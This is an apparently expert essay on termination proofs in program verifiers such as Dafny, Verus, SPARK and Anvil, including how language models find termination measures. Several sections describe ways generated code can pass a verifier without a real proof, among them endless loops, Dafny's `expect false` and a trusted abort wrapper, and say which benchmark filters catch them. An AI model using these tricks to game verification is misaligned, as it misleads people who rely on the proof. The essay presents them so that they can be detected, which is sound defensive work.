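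One of the hardest functions calls itself on 3a and 2b as long as a is positive and smaller than b. Both numbers grow, but the ratio b/a shrinks by a third each time. ACL2s's analysis couldn't prove that the function terminates, but the model found a measure that works, 3b/a rounded down, in two of twenty attempts. Each call lowers 3b/a by b/a, which is more than 1, so the rounded value must fall too.

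The models may have seen some of these problems in training, so Medley and Manolios also made new ones by combining functions. The simplest method merges two functions into one, with a flag that determines which runs. Adding the measures of the two functions gives a measure for the new one. But gpt-oss-120b often failed on the combination even when it could prove that both parts terminate, and explaining the construction in the prompt didn't help much.

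ACL2s is good at separating a function into its individual loops. In the most successful set-up, ACL2s did this first, and the model then supplied measures for the loops that ACL2s couldn't prove alone. This set-up solved 39% more of the combined problems than the model alone, and more than three times as many as ACL2s alone. Dafny and Verus already require a separate measure for each loop, so a model that writes code for them has less splitting to do.

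### Predicting termination without proving it

Language models do well when they only have to say whether a program stops. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2026) tested five models on 2,328 C programs from SV-COMP 2025, about a third of which can run forever. Each model answered ten times per program, and any disagreement counted as "unknown". Under the competition's scoring rules, GPT-5 got 3,520 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 3,448, out of a possible 4,079. That would have put them second and third, behind PROTON with 3,685 and ahead of UAutomizer with 3,334.

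But a model could answer "terminates" without giving any reason. If it answered that a program doesn't terminate, it had to describe an infinite path through the program, and the validator accepted even GPT-5's descriptions for only 41% of the programs it correctly identified as non-terminating. (The study used one validator, whereas the competition accepts a description if any of several validators accepts it.) The scores therefore measure how well models predict termination, not how well they prove it. The traditional tools don't always supply a proof either. According to Sultan and colleagues, PROTON falls back on "high-confidence" checks when deciding that a program terminates.

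A model's prediction of whether a program terminates can help people decide which programs deserve more effort. It is a weak substitute for a termination proof, because accepting it means trusting the model's judgement, which verification was meant to make unnecessary.

### Proving that a program can run forever

When a tool fails to prove termination, either the program can run forever or the tool wasn't good enough. A proof of non-termination establishes the first. The usual evidence is a recurrent set, which is a non-empty set of states from each of which the program can move to a state in the set. *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* (2025) describes recurrent sets as a complete criterion for non-termination. A program that can reach such a set can run forever, and the states in any infinite run form such a set.

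For the faulty binary search in the first section, the single state low = 5 and high = 6 is enough to prove non-termination, because it leads back to itself. The search for a proper factor of 7 never returns to an earlier state, because d keeps growing. The set of all d ≥ 2 still proves that it runs forever, since the guard holds for every d in the set and d + 1 is also in the set.

Raad and colleagues turn this idea into a rule for loops. If the loop body can go from every state where p and the guard hold to a state where both hold again, then the loop can run forever from any of those states. They also show that it is an easy mistake to reverse the condition, requiring instead that every state where both hold after a pass could have come from one where both held before it. The loop `while x > 0 do x := x - 1` meets the reversed condition, because any positive number n could have come from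 n + 1, but it always stops. The correct rule doesn't apply to this loop, since x = 1 leads only to 0.

The tool Pulse∞ is compositional, meaning that it analyses functions separately and combines the results, so it doesn't need a complete program. It analysed the 804,000 lines of the cryptography library OpenSSL in under two minutes, and found eleven previously unknown bugs in 1.3 million lines of code overall. One was in CryptoPP, another cryptography library, where a loop keeps requesting memory until it gets some, which may never happen. Not every report was a practical problem. The developers of libxml2 suggested that the code it flagged might never run.

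Pulse∞ doesn't prove termination, and the lack of a warning from it is poor evidence that a program terminates. On a set of small programs with difficult arithmetic, it missed 25 of the 40 that could run forever.

### Why a timeout can't settle the question

A loop that counts down from 2⁶⁴ to zero would take more than 580 years at a billion passes per second. Any practical test would stop it at the time limit and couldn't distinguish it from a loop that counts up forever. A verifier can almost immediately prove that the countdown terminates, because it can use the counter as a measure that decreases on every pass and doesn't have to run the loop.

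A test can sometimes prove that a program will never terminate. If a deterministic program that reads no further input returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same steps forever. A test that recorded every state would catch the faulty binary search this way, but not the search for a factor of 7, which never repeats a state if integers have unlimited size.

A test that finishes in time is also limited evidence, because it covers only one input. It is still useful, since a user may not care whether a program takes 580 years or runs forever, but it can't replace a termination proof.

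### Should generated code be exempt?

There is a reasonable case for waiving the check. Operating systems and servers are supposed to keep running. Other programs, such as `nextPrime` in Lean's manual, do stop, but this is hard to prove. A strict rule would reject both kinds. The best results above are also for small programs, so a team with a large codebase can't assume that its proofs will be as easy, and might sensibly prefer a proof of partial correctness and good tests to no proof. Rejecting training programs that lack a measure can also discard useful examples, as may have happened in VeruSyn's update.

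These arguments justify exceptions, but I don't think they justify a general waiver.

For the short programs that models write in most benchmarks and training tasks, a measure is usually easy to find, often just n − i. The proof-writing systems in *KVerus* seem to have lost few of their successes because of Verus's new requirement. Proving that the results are correct is much harder, as GPT-5.5's low success rate on VeriContest's proof task showed.

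A general waiver of termination proofs would therefore save little work, and it would let a model avoid the hard part of a proof by adding an endless loop. Granting exemptions one at a time makes more sense, either for a server or for a loop that several tools have failed to prove terminating. The exemption should be visible to callers, as `decreases *` is in Dafny. A training system should give an exempt program full credit only if the task calls for a program that may run forever.

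## What does a termination proof still leave open?

Even if a program uses no exemptions and every loop and recursive call in it has a valid termination measure, it can give its user nothing. It might take centuries to finish, or crash before returning a result. A server, by contrast, should never finish, so a proof that it terminates would show that it's broken.

### Programs that finish too late

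The countdown from 2⁶⁴ in the previous section has a valid measure but takes about 585 years. A function with a lexicographic measure can take far longer. The pair (m, n) proves that the Ackermann function terminates, but Ack(4, 2) has 19,729 digits. Each call adds 1 at most once, and the definition has no other way to produce larger numbers, so the number of calls needed to compute Ack(4, 2) from it is roughly as large as the result, or larger.

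A slow loop is much less useful for cheating than an endless one, though, because the verifier must still prove the postcondition after a loop that stops. Replacing the endless loop in `rolling_max` with the 2⁶⁴ countdown would not help, because the proof would still lack the invariants about `result`.

A termination proof still allows a crude, slow algorithm. A routine could sort a list by trying every ordering until it finds a sorted one. Proving that it terminates takes little more than the fact that such an ordering exists. But a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 77 years.

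The mistake can also be small. *A Fistful of Dollars* (Guéneau, Charguéraud and Pottier, 2018) gives a binary search that is provably correct and always terminates, but is sometimes no faster than checking every element. In the notation of the first section, its faulty line is `low := low + 1` instead of `low := mid + 1`. The postcondition still holds because the array is sorted, so the element at `low` is no larger than the one at `mid`. The measure high − low still falls on every pass. But if the target is larger than everything in an array of a billion elements, the search makes a billion passes instead of about 30.

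### Adding a cost bound

To rule this out, the specification has to limit the number of steps. The simplest way is a ghost counter that goes up on every pass. Here is the correct search with such a counter. It also needs the invariants from the first section, which I leave out:

```
n := length of arr
low := 0;  high := n;  steps := 0          (steps is ghost)
while low < high
  invariant 2^steps * (high - low) <= n
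  invariant steps = 0 or 2^(steps - 1) <= n
  decreases high - low
{
  steps := steps + 1
  mid := (low + high) / 2                  (rounded down)
  if arr[mid] < target
    then low := mid + 1
    else high := mid
}
```

If the loop moves `high`, the distance between the markers, w, becomes w/2, rounded down. If it moves `low`, the new distance is at most that. Each pass therefore at least halves w while doubling 2^steps, so their product can't grow and the first invariant still holds. The second also holds, because w is at least 1 whenever a pass begins, so the first invariant gives 2^steps ≤ n at that point, and the pass then adds 1 to `steps`. When the loop exits, the second invariant limits `steps` to log₂ n + 1, so it is at most 30 for a billion elements.

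This proof fails for the slow version on the first pass. In an array of 8 elements, that pass can reduce the distance only from 8 to 7, so the product is 2 × 7 = 14, which is more than 8.

If a termination measure is a single natural number, its starting value limits how many passes the loop can make. That limit is n for both versions of the search, so it doesn't distinguish them. A lexicographic measure gives no such limit.

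The ghost counter goes up only where the programmer increments it, so the bound still verifies if somebody leaves out `steps := steps + 1` or calls a slow routine inside the loop. Time credits avoid this by building the counting into the proof rules. A routine's precondition states how many credits it needs, and every call or loop pass uses one up. A proof can divide its credits among several parts of the program, but can't copy them or create more. A routine that verifies with k credits therefore takes at most k steps, which also proves that it terminates. Credits resemble recursion fuel, but they exist only in the proof, so running out makes the proof fail and never changes the program's result.

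Guéneau and colleagues used time credits in Rocq to prove that the repaired binary search takes time proportional to log n. Unused credits can also be stored with a data structure to cover the time of a slow operation later. Charguéraud and Pottier had already used this to verify an OCaml implementation of union-find, a data structure that records which items belong to the same group. They proved that its average time per operation grows no faster than the inverse of the Ackermann function, which is below 5 for any number of items that a computer could store.

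These bounds are in steps, not seconds, and they exist only if someone writes them into the specification. A benchmark's time limit takes less work to set up and measures real time, but only on the inputs tested.

### Dafny's `expect false`

A program can get past the verifier by crashing. A postcondition applies only when a routine returns, and a routine that halts the whole program never returns. The routine can do this without a loop, so a termination check may have nothing to examine.

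In Dafny, one statement is enough. `expect` tests a condition when the program runs and halts the program if the condition is false. The verifier therefore takes the condition as true from that point on:

```
method ProperFactorOfSeven() returns (d: int)
  ensures 1 < d < 7 && 7 % d == 0
{
  expect false;
}
```

Dafny accepts `expect false` without a `decreases *` anywhere. The verifier treats it just like `assume false`, but the compiler keeps the test, so the program halts with an error message instead of returning a wrong result. Partial correctness holds vacuously because the program never returns.

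The statement has honest uses. Dafny can't verify a random number generator written in another language, for example, but a programmer can call it and then write `expect r < n` to make sure that the result is in range. Programmers can also put `expect` after an `assert` of the same condition to test the compiler. (In the opposite order the `assert` would prove nothing, because the verifier would already have assumed its condition.)

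But the same pattern gets an unproved algorithm past the verifier. An earlier section had a square root routine that checked its guess and looped forever if the guess was wrong. Requiring a termination measure exposed it. This version has no loop to expose:

```
r := guess(x);
expect r*r <= x < (r+1)*(r+1);
```

If `guess` always terminates, the routine passes every termination check, and nobody has to prove that `guess` finds the root. The program may be sensible for someone who prefers a crash to a wrong answer, but it doesn't satisfy a task that asks for a verified square root. DafnyBench's stated rule forbids `assume false` and `{:verify false}`, and a filter that searched only for those two would miss this routine. A Dafny filter should also search for `expect`, at least in tasks that have no unverified external code.

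### Panics in Verus

A Rust program can panic, which Rust's *Panic* describes as a way to stop a function from returning normally after an error it isn't expected to recover from. By default, a panic unwinds the thread's stack, exiting the pending calls one by one and cleaning up after each. Rust's *Function abort* documents an alternative that ends the process immediately, without the cleanup.

Verus lets an executable function unwind unless its signature includes `no_unwind`. Verus' *Unwinding signature* describes a function, `get`, that is deliberately allowed to unwind. The function looks up the element at position i of a collection. Its postcondition requires that i is in range and that the result is the element at that position. If i is out of range, no result can satisfy this, so the function can meet its contract only by not returning. A separate `no_unwind` clause rules out a panic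 when i is in range. Without it, a function that always panicked would also meet the contract.

In practice, a model can't simply write `panic!()` in place of an answer, because Verus' standard library, *vstd* (2025), requires a proof that any panic is unreachable, unless whoever builds the library turns on the `allow_panic` feature. Its `runtime_assert` looks like Dafny's `expect` but has the condition as a precondition, so the programmer must prove the condition before the program tests it. Verus also requires proof that arithmetic doesn't overflow. Rust's own array indexing panics on a bad index, but Verus' *Memory safety is conditional on verification* shows that a Verus version can require the caller to prove that the index is good.

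What remains is code that Verus trusts:

```
#[verifier::external_body]
fn stop()
    ensures false,
{
    std::process::abort()
}
```

The contract on `stop()` is true because `abort` never returns. Any function that calls `stop()` can then meet any postcondition. It also passes Verus' termination check, because the check assumes that callees terminate and `stop()` does end the process. The usual filters help here, such as VeriContest's `--no-cheating` flag, which blocks `external_body`.

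Verus sometimes forbids unwinding, for example while a thread is changing shared data. Threads that share data may rely on it meeting some condition, which a thread can break briefly while making a change. If the thread panicked at that moment, other threads could carry on with the broken data, or the program could catch the panic and continue. In either case, the fact that the function never returned would not make the program safe, much as it doesn't when a lemma never terminates but the compiler erases it.

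### Exceptions in SPARK

According to AdaCore, a SPARK procedure that may raise an exception has to list it in its contract under `Exceptional_Cases`, with a postcondition for that case. The documentation's example adds 1 to every element of an array and raises `Overflow` if an element already has the largest possible value. Its exceptional postcondition requires the variable `Index` to hold the position of such an element. If a caller's precondition excludes elements with that value, the programmer can then prove that the exception never occurs.

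GNATprove must prove that any exception not listed in a procedure's contract is unreachable, and likewise any assertion of `False`. Listing an exception doesn't excuse ordinary run-time errors such as overflow, which the programmer must always rule out. So a procedure can avoid its postcondition by raising an exception only if its contract permits that, and a reviewer who fixed the contract in advance would already have decided whether to allow it.

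Ending the program with `OS_Exit` is easier to miss, because SPARK counts it as non-termination. GNATprove checks by default that functions terminate, but for procedures it proves only partial correctness. A procedure without `Always_Terminates` may therefore exit the program and satisfy its postcondition vacuously.

| Tool | How a routine might stop without returning | What the verifier demands | Can callers see it? |
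|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | `expect false` | Nothing | No, it is in the body |
| Verus | `panic!` | Proof that it is unreachable, unless `allow_panic` is on | No, the feature is a build setting |
| Verus | A trusted wrapper around `abort` | Nothing beyond the trusted contract | Only in the wrapper's own contract |
| SPARK | An exception | An entry in the contract, or proof that it is unreachable | Yes |
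| SPARK | `OS_Exit` | Nothing, unless the procedure must terminate | Yes, in the termination contract |

### Running out of memory

Program proofs usually assume enough memory. SPARK's documentation is unusually explicit about this and includes running out of stack or heap memory in its list of permitted outcomes.

The problem is most obvious with recursion. A function that sums the first n numbers by calling itself on n − 1 can be proved to terminate, using n as the measure, and to return the right sum. But the machine has to store every pending call. If each takes 32 bytes, an 8-megabyte stack fills up after about 262,000 calls, so the function would crash on an input of a million unless the compiler turned the recursion into a loop.

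Like slowness, this doesn't let anyone avoid a proof. The verifier assumes there is enough memory, so the programmer still has to prove the result correct for n = 1,000,000. A ghost counter could limit the call depth, just as it limited the passes of the binary search.

### Programs that should run forever

For a server, the demand for a termination measure is simply wrong. Its main loop might look like this:

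```
while true
  decreases *
{
  request := receive();
  reply := handle(request);
  send(reply);
}
```

Partial correctness is enough for this loop, but the exemption from proving termination should not extend to the methods it calls. Dafny lets a method marked `decreases *` call methods that have ordinary termination proofs, so `handle` can still be proved to terminate, which ensures that no single request keeps the server busy forever.

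An interpreter is a similar case, because it should run forever when its input program does. The natural specification is that any result the interpreter returns is the program's result. An interpreter that hangs on every program satisfies this, so a good specification also requires the interpreter to return whenever the program stops.

Partial correctness is a safety property, meaning it requires that something bad never happens. A run that violates a safety property does so at a definite moment, and nothing afterwards can undo the violation. For partial correctness, that moment is when the program returns a wrong result. Termination is a liveness property, meaning it requires that something good eventually happens. No finite part of a run can violate a liveness property, because the good thing might still happen later. Total correctness combines partial correctness and termination.

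A server that never answers satisfies every safety property about its answers, since it sends no wrong reply and reveals no secrets. A specification that contains only safety properties therefore has the same loophole as a postcondition without a termination check. Requiring `handle` to terminate only partly closes it, because the message may never arrive, or the server may crash halfway and lose its record of the work in progress.

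### A controller that never gets there

*Anvil* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework, built on Verus, that gives an example of a better specification. The framework is for programs that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters of machines. These programs, called controllers, repeatedly compare the cluster's state with a description of the desired state and correct any difference.

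One of their examples comes from an unverified controller for ZooKeeper, a service that helps distributed programs coordinate. To set up ZooKeeper, the controller creates a network service, a configuration and then the application itself:

```
if not service_exists() {
  create_service();
  create_configuration();
}
create_application();
```

If the controller crashes just after it creates the service, Kubernetes restarts it and the controller runs this code again. The service now exists, so the controller skips both lines inside the `if`, and the configuration is never created. Every later run finishes promptly. A termination proof for this code would succeed, but ZooKeeper would still never work.

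Bugs that keep a controller from ever reaching the desired state are common. Sun and colleagues report that testing tools had found 70 of them in 16 popular controllers, which was 69% of all the bugs the tools found. Sun, Gu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anvil*, a shorter article on the project, that such bugs are hard to detect by testing because a stuck controller looks just like a slow one.

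Anvil's specification is a formula in temporal logic, which describes how a system changes over time. It uses □ for "now and always from now on" and ◇ for "now or at some later time":

for every description d: □( □ desire(d) ⇒ ◇□ match(d) )

Here desire(d) means d is the current description of the desired state, and match(d) means the cluster matches d. So if the description stops changing, the cluster must eventually match it and keep matching it. A controller that does nothing fails this requirement, unless the cluster already matched. The ZooKeeper controller also fails it, because match(d) never becomes true after the crash.

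The formula is also vacuously true if people keep changing the description forever, because □ desire(d) is then false for every d and the formula requires nothing of the controller. Strictly, it guarantees success only after the last change. Sun and colleagues argue that it achieves more in practice, because a controller has no way to detect which change is the last and so has to treat every one as if it might be. That is convincing for any description that stays in place long enough, but the formula sets no limit on how long that is, so a controller that took 585 years would satisfy it.

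### What has to be fair

No controller can satisfy the formula on its own, because the cluster won't change if the machine never runs the controller or the network never delivers its messages. The proof therefore needs fairness assumptions. Anvil uses weak fairness, which means that an action that stays possible eventually happens. An ordinary termination proof makes a similar but unstated assumption that the machine always goes on to execute the next statement.

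Weak fairness alone isn't enough, and Anvil adds two assumptions:

- **Crashes and failed requests.** These can happen any number of times but must eventually stop. If the controller could crash at every step forever, it would never finish anything. Assuming at most one crash would make the proof easier, but the result would be worth much less.
- **Other controllers.** Kubernetes has a built-in controller that updates the same application object to report its status. When two updates collide, only one succeeds, so the built-in controller could win every time. Anvil assumes that it eventually pauses until the other controller has made its update.

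In a large cluster, machines fail all the time, so the assumption about crashes may never literally come true. The argument about the last change helps here as well, since a controller can't know which crash is the last one. *KUBEDIRECT*, a faster cluster manager for short-lived programs, has an assumption that fits such a cluster better. *KUBEDIRECT* (2026) requires only that its controllers are all connected infinitely often, each time for long enough to pass messages from one end of the chain to the other. Failures can then go on forever, provided that there are enough quiet periods between them. (It calls one of its properties a "safety invariant" although the property contains the word "eventually", so with these labels, too, it pays to read the definition.)

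A termination proof can also be vacuous if its assumptions contradict each other. Anvil's theorem covers every execution that its model of the cluster allows. If two assumptions contradicted each other, the model would allow no executions, and the theorem would hold for any controller, including one that does nothing. Someone has to check that the assumptions can all be true together and that they describe a real cluster.

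### Proving that something eventually happens

The basic step in such a proof is that P leads to Q, meaning that whenever P holds, Q holds then or later. Suppose that P is "a request is waiting" and Q is "the server has handled it", and that failures have already stopped. The rule Anvil uses has four conditions:

1. Whatever happens next, the request is still waiting or the server has handled it.
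2. If the server handles the request, Q holds.
3. While the request is waiting, the server is able to handle it.
4. Handling requests is weakly fair.

Like a termination measure, the rule covers only one step at a time. A chain of these steps leads from any state of the cluster to the desired state. Termination is part of the argument, because the proof has to show that the controller's current run ends, a new one starts, and the new run reaches the desired state.

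Sun and colleagues verified controllers for ZooKeeper, RabbitMQ and FluentBit. The ZooKeeper controller has 1,134 lines of executable code, and its liveness proof has 7,245. The ZooKeeper proof took about two person-months, and verifying the other two controllers took about two person-weeks. The work also exposed bugs. One version of the ZooKeeper controller kept trying to change a field that Kubernetes doesn't let anyone change, so it could never finish. The RabbitMQ controller gave the same name to the network services of different clusters, and would have changed one object back and forth forever. That bug violates the last □ in the formula, because the cluster matches the description briefly but doesn't stay that way.

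Language models succeed less often on these proofs than on most others. Yang and colleagues took tasks from eight verified systems and removed the human-written helper lemmas. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, proved 87% of these tasks overall but only 41% of those from Anvil's controllers, at an average cost of $96 each. The controller tasks average about 2,000 lines of specification. *ExVerus* describes a failed attempt at a similar task, proving that a property of a controller eventually holds and then holds forever. The attempt left the proof of the key step empty for the solver to fill in, and Verus rejected it.

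### An endless loop under a liveness proof

Verus has no temporal logic, so Anvil proves liveness for a model of the controller written in ghost code. A separate proof connects the model to the Rust program. The function `step`, which performs one step of the controller's work, has a postcondition that requires its result to be the same as the model's.

In 2024, Verus still accepted executable loops without a termination measure. If `step` had contained an endless loop, it would have satisfied its postcondition vacuously, and the controller would have hung there despite a valid proof that its model always reaches the desired state. Nothing suggests that any of the three controllers contains such a loop, and Verus would now reject one by default. But a liveness proof about a model applies to the running program only if every step of the program returns, so even a controller that should run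 forever needs termination proofs for the code inside its main loop.
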